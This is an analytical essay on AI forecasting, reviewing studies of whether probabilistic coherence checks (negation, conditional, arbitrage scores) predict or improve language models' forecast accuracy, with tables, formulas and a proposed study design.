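### Why might conditional questions predict accuracy best?

On news questions, the three checks that a constant 50% forecaster fails have correlations from 0.63 to 0.77. Of the seven checks that it passes, only the "and" check has a similarly high correlation. The other six have correlations from −0.36 to 0.30.

Timid forecasting could produce this pattern. Suppose the right forecasts are 20% that an American AI law passes, 30% that Canada adopts a policy if the law passes, and therefore 6% that both happen. A timid forecaster has the same information but moves every answer halfway to 50%, so it gives 35%, 40% and 28%. It still passes the negation check, because its forecasts of 35% for the law passing and 65% for it failing add up to 100%. But it fails the conditional check, because its first two forecasts imply a 14% chance of both events, half of the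 28% it gave directly. Its arbitrage score on that check is 0.030, three times the threshold for a violation. Its expected Brier score on the American law also gets worse, from 0.160 to 0.183.

If forecasters differ mainly in how timid they are, the conditional score will follow the Brier score closely and the negation score won't. The negation score could even correlate negatively with accuracy, because the arbitrage metric penalizes errors near 0% and 100% most, and only bold forecasters give probabilities that extreme. This account fits the comparison in an earlier section, where GPT-4o-mini, answering directly, beat o1-mini on the seven checks that a constant forecaster passes and lost on the other three.

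This would be a real reason for the conditional check to predict accuracy, but a tester could measure timidity directly, without writing any related questions, by averaging how far a model's forecasts are from 50%. Someone could use Paleka and colleagues' published forecasts to check whether the conditional score predicts accuracy better than this simpler measure.

### General ability and other confounds

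Paleka and colleagues accept that general ability explains part of the correlation, since a better model may be better at everything, including forecasting and arithmetic. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The correlations were 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions.

If general ability were the only link between coherence and accuracy, and MMLU measured it perfectly, then:

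correlation of coherence and accuracy = (correlation of coherence and MMLU) × (correlation of MMLU and accuracy)

The product can't be larger than 0.55 on platform questions or 0.38 on news questions. The conditional score is well above both limits, so MMLU results don't fully account for it. But an academic exam is an imperfect measure of ability, and a better measure might account for more. The combined arbitrage score, at 0.62 and 0.49, is only slightly ahead of MMLU, and there are too few forecasters for that lead to be meaningful. Published exam results are free and might be nearly as good a guide for someone choosing a model.

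Paleka and colleagues also left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as Llama 3.1 8B answering directly, because they expected these forecasters to make the correlation look stronger. That reason is fair, but the exclusion depends on knowing the outcomes. Someone who has only coherence scores can't tell which forecasters are worse than chance, and would rank a coherent but confidently wrong forecaster near the top.

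The models' training data also ended at different dates. A model with more recent data has more background on questions about the summer of 2024, which helps its Brier score regardless of its coherence. Paleka and colleagues note that a stronger model can score worse because its data is older. These differences could make the measured correlation between coherence and accuracy weaker than the true one, or stronger if the models with the latest data were also the most coherent.

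### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models and found an even closer match, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between average Dutch-book profit and Brier score (approximate 95% interval 0.74 to 0.97). A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. At 0.91, a model's places in the two rankings typically differed by less than two.

The accuracy ranking doesn't mean much, though, because the models were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. A forecaster could ignore each stock's history and always give the four ranges probabilities of 16%, 34%, 34% and 16%. If those were the true frequencies, its expected score on the 14 questions would be 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. The difference in Brier score was statistically significant for only 32 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 101 for the difference in profit.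 So the most coherent models forecast stock returns only slightly better than the others, and not well enough to be useful.

The coherence and accuracy scores match partly because both come from the same 14 forecasts, and an incoherent set always has a worse Brier score than the nearest coherent one. On average, making a set of Mistral Small 3.2's forecasts coherent required moving at least one forecast by about 20 points. That incoherence adds at least 0.2² / 14, or about 0.003, to its Brier score, and would add 0.04 if all 14 forecasts had to move that far. The gap between the best and worst models was only 0.019, so incoherence alone could account for much of the worst models' disadvantage. Incoherence has a negligible effect on the Brier score of a model as coherent as GPT-OSS-120B, so any link between coherence and accuracy among the best models must have another cause.

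Some models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would improve both scores and create a correlation unrelated to forecasting skill. This probably had little effect, because a model that remembered many of the returns would have scored far better than 0.197.

### Tasks with known answers, and predictable changes of mind

Potash tested models on constructed problems whose answers can be calculated. This avoids the luck in real outcomes and allows another comparison of models, with both columns in log-odds.

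| Model | Average gap between direct and assembled answers | Average error of direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.85, but the ordinary correlation is 0.58, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.93. The ordinary correlation is lower because Gemini's errors were almost twice as large as GLM's, even though the two models were equally incoherent.

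He et al. report a similar link for predictable changes of mind, measured by their Martingale Score. They tested each setup, a combination of one model, one prompt and one style of reasoning, on more than 100 questions. Setups with higher Martingale Scores had worse Brier scores, even after controlling for the model, prompt, style of reasoning and subject. For forecasts with step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25.

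These forecasters were therefore close to chance throughout, and the same few models supplied all the data points. He and colleagues describe the link as causal because they also varied the prompt. But one of their prompts told the model to stick to its first opinion, which could harm accuracy in other ways. They also concede that they didn't demonstrate the link for decisions about academic papers, although elsewhere they describe it as positive in every setup. They attribute this to noise in the reviewers' decisions. That may be right, but a measure intended for subjects without clear answers ought to work on this one.

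### Are a model's more coherent answers more accurate?

Potash provides the most direct evidence within a single model. For each of 130 comparisons, he measured the gap between the model's direct answer and the one assembled from its other answers. He also measured the direct answer's error, which is its distance from the correct answer. The next table gives the rank correlation between gap and error, along with the average error when the gap was small (at most 0.1) and when it was large (above 0.5).

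| Model | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Error, small gap | Error, large gap | Number of large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 (0.45 to 0.76) | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 (0.39 to 0.68) | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.66) | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 (0.33 to 0.64) | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 |
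| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 (0.30 to 0.66) | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.55) | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 |

In every model, answers with large gaps had between two and five times the error of answers with small ones. Potash notes that part of this is automatic. Let A be the direct answer, D the assembled answer and T the correct one, all in log-odds. By the triangle inequality:

|A − D| ≤ |A − T| + |D − T|

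When a model's direct answer differs from the one its other answers imply, at least one of the two is wrong by at least half the gap. Suppose the direct answer is 70% and the implied answer is 40%, a gap of 1.25 in log-odds. Wherever the correct answer lies, the two errors add up to at least 1.25, so at least one of them is 0.63 or more.

If the errors in A and D were independent, followed the same bell curve, and were no larger on hard questions than on easy ones, the rank correlation between the gap and the direct answer's error would still be about 0.37, because that error is one of the two parts of the gap. All seven models have correlations above 0.37, and for GPT, Grok and GLM the whole interval is above it.

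The automatic part is probably smaller than 0.37, because a mistake in reading the evidence affects both the direct and the assembled answer, and shared errors cancel out of the gap between them. If the errors in the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, the automatic part falls to about 0.17. The rest of the correlation presumably arises because hard questions make a model both less accurate and less consistent.

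That is useful if the tester can't see which questions are hard, but in this study they often could. Across all models, direct answers were off by an average of 0.09 on tasks that gave every probability as a number and 0.69 on tasks that used words such as "usually". The gaps were generally larger on the verbal tasks too, so pooling both kinds of task produces a correlation between gap and error even if the gap doesn't predict error within either kind. The error on verbal tasks also depends partly on whether the number the model assigns to "usually" matches the one the author had in mind.

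The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the calculation treats all 130 comparisons as independent even though 80 of them come in pairs that use the same direct answer.

### When coherence is a poor guide

A small gap is weaker evidence of accuracy than a large gap is of error. When the two routes agreed to within 0.1, Gemini's direct answers were still off by 0.41 on average, which is the difference between 50% and 60%. The triangle inequality doesn't limit the error in this case, because two answers can agree perfectly and both be far from the truth.

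Questions about popular misconceptions are an extreme case. A 2023 study by Raj and colleagues, cited by Paleka and colleagues, found little or no correlation between paraphrase consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models that repeat common falsehoods. We should expect this if a model has learned a myth well enough to repeat it however the question is worded. A forecasting model that has absorbed the conventional wisdom about a country's politics may likewise make coherent but wrong forecasts for years.

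You can't tell which answer is wrong even from a large gap. When the gap was large, the assembled answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) had two systems, Jev and Laya, sort 1,000 customer requests into 150 specific types, once directly and once by way of ten broad categories. The two routes often disagreed for both systems, but going through the broad categories lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. From the disagreement alone, a tester could have told that something was wrong with both systems, but not which route was better. In another of Joy's tests, the longer route raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 points but made its confidence much less well calibrated, so which route is better can also depend on the measure.

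A correlation among existing models also doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues made GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more coherent without reliably improving their accuracy. One repair that Yuan and colleagues tried eliminated partition and threshold violations but made the Brier score 4% worse. As Paleka and colleagues warn, if developers start training models for coherence, a high score may stop indicating anything besides coherence.

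### Evidence from people

Researchers studied this question in people before language models could forecast. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang and colleagues analysed nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. The combined forecasts were more accurate when the researchers gave less weight to people who contradicted themselves.

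Karvetski and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), asked people extra, logically related questions to measure their coherence. They used the answers to correct each person's forecasts and to decide how much weight each person should get. This improved on a simple average by up to 30%. That figure includes the benefit of the corrections, so it doesn't measure how well coherence identifies good forecasters.

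In *How Generalizable Is Good Judgment?* (2017), Mellers and colleagues gave laboratory tests to superforecasters, who had already been identified by their accuracy, and to less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. The superforecasters did as well as or better than the other groups on coherence.

These results make a link between coherence and accuracy in language models more plausible, but they may not carry over. Some people answer surveys carelessly, which makes their answers both incoherent and inaccurate, and coherence is a good way to find these people. Language models don't get bored during a survey, so their contradictions may have other causes and be a weaker sign of poor forecasts.

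### A study that would settle it

None of these studies measured coherence first and then waited for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues used questions that had already resolved, Andrews and Sarkar used past returns, and Potash calculated his answers. To find out whether coherence predicts later accuracy, researchers would have to:

1. collect forecasts on open questions from many models, along with forecasts on questions logically related to each one;
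2. publish the coherence scores, and the accuracy ranking they predict, before any question resolves;
3. use separate runs for the coherence score and the Brier score, so that one run's random errors don't affect both;
4. keep every forecaster in the analysis, including those that turn out worse than chance;
5. test whether coherence predicts accuracy better than exam results, earlier Brier scores, the average distance from 50%, or the variation between repeated answers.

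All the models would have to answer the same questions, since Brier scores depend on which questions are asked. Paleka and colleagues' *Pitfalls* paper recommends also reporting calibration and a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes that a coherence test can miss.

Testing whether coherence predicts accuracy across models would require many models. With 30 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.73. That would be enough to show that coherence and accuracy are linked, but not how strongly. There may not be 30 independent frontier models, because many share a developer.

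Comparing the accuracy of a model's coherent and incoherent answers would require many questions, because a single outcome carries little information. If 20% is the right forecast for an event, a forecaster that gives 20% scores 0.64 when the event happens and 0.04 when it doesn't. Its score averages 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If the model's incoherent answers are off by 10 points and its coherent ones are exactly right, their expected scores differ by only 0.01. With a standard deviation of 0.24 in both groups, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 9,000 questions in each group. If the incoherent answers are off by 20 points, about 560 in each group would be enough.

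The 2028 benchmark has 900 base questions, enough to detect only a large effect for a single model. But researchers could run it now and have nearly all the answers by early 2028. They could also check whether the correlation between coherence and accuracy is weaker for the questions that take longest to resolve. If it fades within a year, there would be little reason to rely on it for forecasts about 2050.

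## Does making forecasts coherent make them more accurate?

The theorem described earlier guarantees that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a better total Brier score however the questions resolve. It doesn't guarantee a better score on any particular question, so moving forecasts to the nearest coherent set can make an accurate one worse, as Yuan and colleagues warn.

### A better total can include a worse forecast

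Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent pair, measured by squared distance, is 45% for both. Whether switching to that pair improves accuracy depends on the true probabilities. The table shows the squared distance from the truth before and after the switch. The first two cases come from Yuan and colleagues.

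| True chances of winning by 1% and by 5% | Error on the 1% margin | Error on the 5% margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.0100 → 0.0025 | 0.0100 → 0.0025 | 0.020 → 0.005 |
| 40% and 30% | 0 → 0.0025 | 0.0400 → 0.0225 | 0.040 → 0.025 |
| 30% and 30% | 0.0100 → 0.0225 | 0.0400 → 0.0225 | 0.050 → 0.045 |

The total falls in every row, but the forecast for the 1% margin gets worse in two of the three. If the true probabilities are s for the 1% margin and t for the 5% margin, the changes are:

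change in the total = −0.005 − 0.1 × (s − t)

change for the 1% margin alone = 0.0425 − 0.1 × s

Since s can't be smaller than t, the total error always falls by at least 0.005. But the error for the 1% margin rises whenever s is below 42.5%. If you care only about that margin and added the other question just to test coherence, the theorem doesn't guarantee that your forecast will get more accurate.

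The same thing can happen with real forecasts. Yuan and colleagues' test of GPT-5.1 included questions and their opposites. The simplest repair is to average the forecast for each question with the one that its opposite implies. For any outcome:

squared error of the average = average of the two squared errors − (gap between the two forecasts)² / 4

GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites, an average of 0.164. The average squared gap was 0.047, so the formula gives the repaired forecasts a score of 0.164 − 0.012, or about 0.152. This is better than the earlier average, as the theorem guarantees. But the score on the original questions was already 0.152, so the repair would improve only the score on the opposites.

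### Repair by arbitrage

The arbitrage metric produces a repaired set of forecasts as a by-product, because the trader who exploits a contradiction moves the prices until they are coherent. Paleka and colleagues turned this into a forecasting system called ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, it:

1. generates the related questions for a chosen check, such as the question's negation;
2. asks a language model for the probability of each;
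3. calculates the prices that give the trader the largest guaranteed profit;
4. returns the new price for the original question and discards the others.

The system can apply several checks in a row, giving more weight to a forecast that already combines several answers. For example, after it averages a forecast with the answer to one paraphrase of the question, the result has a weight of 2, so adding one more answer moves the forecast only a third of the way toward that answer in log-odds.

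The repaired forecasts can still be incoherent, even on the check used to repair them. Suppose a model gives a question 50%, a paraphrase 60%, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70%. The system averages the original with its paraphrase and returns about 55%. If someone asks it the first paraphrase instead, it averages 60% and 70% and returns about 65%.

Paleka and colleagues' solution is to apply the system to its own output. A second round averages 55% and 65% to get about 60% for the original question. After r rounds, the result is:

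log-odds of the forecast = sum over i from 0 to r of C(r, i) / 2^r × (log-odds of the answer to the i-th rewording)

Here the 0th rewording is the original question, and C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from r. After four rounds the weights are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, so the answer to the original question gets only a sixteenth of the weight. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the forecasts converge to values strictly between 0 and 1, the violations shrink to zero. The proof doesn't show that those values are accurate. Any small change of meaning in each rewording could also build up over the rounds.

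Repeated rounds are also expensive. Using all ten checks takes 49 calls to a language model per question for one round, and 49^r for r rounds. Paleka and colleagues estimate that even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini, one round would cost about 2 cents per question and four rounds would cost $2,500. They therefore tested only negation, paraphrase, those two together, and expected evidence. They applied the expected evidence check up to four times, each time with a new related event. A true recursion would have needed questions of the form "P given (Q given R)", which have no meaning in probability theory.

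The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on questions based on news articles, after four rounds or repetitions. Each percentage is the share of tuples that violated the check, according to the arbitrage threshold.

| Measure | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% | 53% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% | 18% |
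| Expected evidence | 27% | 25% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| And | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| But | 75% | 91% | 79% | 97% | 68% |
| Conditional | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Average arbitrage score | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced violations of the check it used, but didn't reliably reduce violations of the others. Repairing negation more than tripled violations of the "and" rule and made the forecasts less coherent overall. A shift towards 50% could explain part of this, since results also got worse on the "but" and conditional checks, which a forecaster who always says 50% fails. The shift can't explain the "and" result, because that forecaster would pass the "and" check.

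Repairing negation also worsened the Brier score, from 0.185 for the direct forecasts to 0.204 after one round, probably because GPT-4o-mini answered negated questions badly. If the system had used plain averages, the formula above would imply that the forecasts derived from negated questions scored at least 0.223. This is only a rough estimate because the system averages log-odds, but GPT-5.1's answers to opposites were also worse than its direct answers. More rounds wouldn't fix the problem, because negated questions always keep half the total weight.

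The paraphrase repair improved the Brier score by 5%, and the expected evidence repair improved it by 6%. Paleka and colleagues don't consider these gains reliable, and coherence may not have caused them. Both repairs combine several answers, which often improves a forecast by reducing noise. To separate the effect of coherence from that of noise reduction, a researcher would have to compare each repair with an average of the same number of repeated answers to the original question. For expected evidence, Paleka and colleagues suggest another comparison, with a model that considers the related questions in its reasoning before it answers.

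### How much does averaging achieve by itself?

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured the benefit of combining forecasts of the same event, without using logical relations between questions. Their system, built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, has ten agents search the news and forecast independently. The researchers used a set of ForecastBench questions to compare several ways of combining the ten forecasts into one.

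| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Plain average of ten | 0.1140 |
| A language model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A language model reads all ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| A language model searches for facts that would settle the disagreements | 0.1125 |

The plain average improved on a single forecast by 3.6% and beat both methods in which a model only read the existing forecasts. Alur and colleagues found that those models gave too much weight to outliers. The method that added new searches did better, partly because it kept the plain average unless the model was highly confident in its change. Disagreement between forecasts was therefore useful for deciding what to look up.

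The same study shows that making forecasts more accurate can make them less coherent. Language models' forecasts are often too close to 50%, so Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of each averaged forecast by √3, which pushes it towards 0% or 100%. This improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. But the same correction would change coherent forecasts of 40%, 30% and 30% for three candidates to about 33%, 19% and 19%, which add up to only 71%.

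### Reconciling forecasts with their reasoning

The projection to 45% and 45% treats both election forecasts as equally reliable, because it uses only the numbers. Yuan and colleagues argue that the reasoning behind each forecast can show which one to change. One forecast's reasoning might focus on party politics and the other's on polls and the economy. A model that reads both can use all the evidence for each forecast.

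In this method, GPT-5.1 first forecasts each question in a cluster of related ones and gives a short explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads the whole cluster and answers "yes" or "no" to one question at a time. The new forecast is the probability the smaller model gives to "yes", divided by the total it gives to "yes" and "no".

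Yuan and colleagues trained the smaller model to minimise:

loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts + 0.33 × coherence penalty

The Brier score uses the known outcomes of past ForecastBench questions. The other two terms also cover the related questions, which had no recorded outcomes. All the training questions resolved before March 2026, and the test questions came out after both models were released.

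Averaged over three training runs, the method lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375, a 9.3% improvement. Violations fell by 89% for negation, 90% for partitions and 82.5% for thresholds. The table compares the method with other methods and with versions of it that lack one component. Every figure is a change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. The third column combines negations and partitions.

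| Method | Brier score | Negation and partition violations | Threshold violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection to the nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the rules but no reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Log-odds multiplied by √3 | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
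| Full method without the coherence penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Full method with repeated runs instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the reasoning | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |

Two methods removed every violation, but one made the forecasts slightly more accurate and the other made them less accurate. Projection improved the Brier score by 2.8%, although Yuan and colleagues scored only the original questions, for which the theorem does not guarantee an improvement. In the other method, untrained GPT-5.1 revised the same forecasts under explicit instructions not to make arbitrary changes just to satisfy the rules, and its revised forecasts were less accurate than the originals.

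The full method was much more coherent than the average of ten runs, but it wasn't clearly more accurate, since the difference between their Brier scores could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The full method needs about seven GPT-5.1 forecasts per original question, and the average needs ten. If you need only one accurate forecast, averaging ten answers to the same question might work about as well, and it requires no training or related questions.

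### What caused the improvement?

Removing the reasoning cut the full method's improvement in accuracy from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as for projection, even though the forecasts remained almost as coherent. The drop was statistically significant.

Removing the coherence penalty didn't reduce accuracy. The measured improvement was slightly larger without it, at 9.7%, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The related questions also added little, since accuracy still improved by 8.9% when the smaller model instead read ten sets of reasoning about the same question. So the coherence penalty made the forecasts more coherent without measurably changing their accuracy.

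Training on known outcomes may have contributed to the gain, but it's unclear how much. Untrained GPT-5.1 improved by 5.8% when it read the reasoning, without learning from any outcomes. The full method improved more, possibly because of its training, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.17) and the two used different models. Yuan and colleagues didn't train a version on coherence without outcomes, so their experiments can't show whether that would improve accuracy.

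Results by question type also suggest that coherence and accuracy improved for different reasons. Partition violations fell by 94% on questions generated from datasets but by only 79% on questions from prediction platforms, where the Brier score improved more (11.1%, compared with 7.7%).

Answers to the opposite questions improved most. Their Brier score fell by 20%, from 0.176 to 0.141, which nearly closed the gap with the original questions. This matters because users may word a question either way and should get equally good answers.

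The method handles only negations, partitions and thresholds, and someone has to specify how the questions are related. Yuan and colleagues also say that cost and running time prevented them from reconciling large sets of questions.

### Training a model to be coherent

Training for accuracy alone seems to make models somewhat more coherent. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model without the coherence penalty, violations fell by 52% for negations and partitions and by 37% for thresholds. That model could read the forecasts for related questions, which made consistency easier.

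*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes a small model trained without rewarding coherence. Its training rewarded correct answers and a good Brier score on questions drawn from news articles. The 15% fall in its arbitrage score and 4% fall in its frequentist score, mentioned earlier, were therefore side effects of learning to forecast. They are much smaller than the reductions Yuan and colleagues achieved by penalizing incoherence directly, though the tests were different.

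Training on coherence alone would be more useful for long-range questions, because it needs no outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar propose using the Dutch-book profit as a training reward, since it gives an exact score for a whole set of answers, but they haven't tested this. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model to reproduce the output of ArbitrageForecaster, so that it gives the repaired forecasts directly.

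To stop a model from learning to pass only a few familiar checks, Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing the checks at random or having a second model write questions that the first is likely to fail. Neither method would catch a dogmatic forecaster, because its forecasts are coherent no matter how wrong they are. Yuan and colleagues' loss function discourages dogmatic answers by penalising bad predictions of known outcomes and large departures from the original forecasts. For a question about 2050, only the second penalty is available, and its usefulness depends on how good the original forecasts were.
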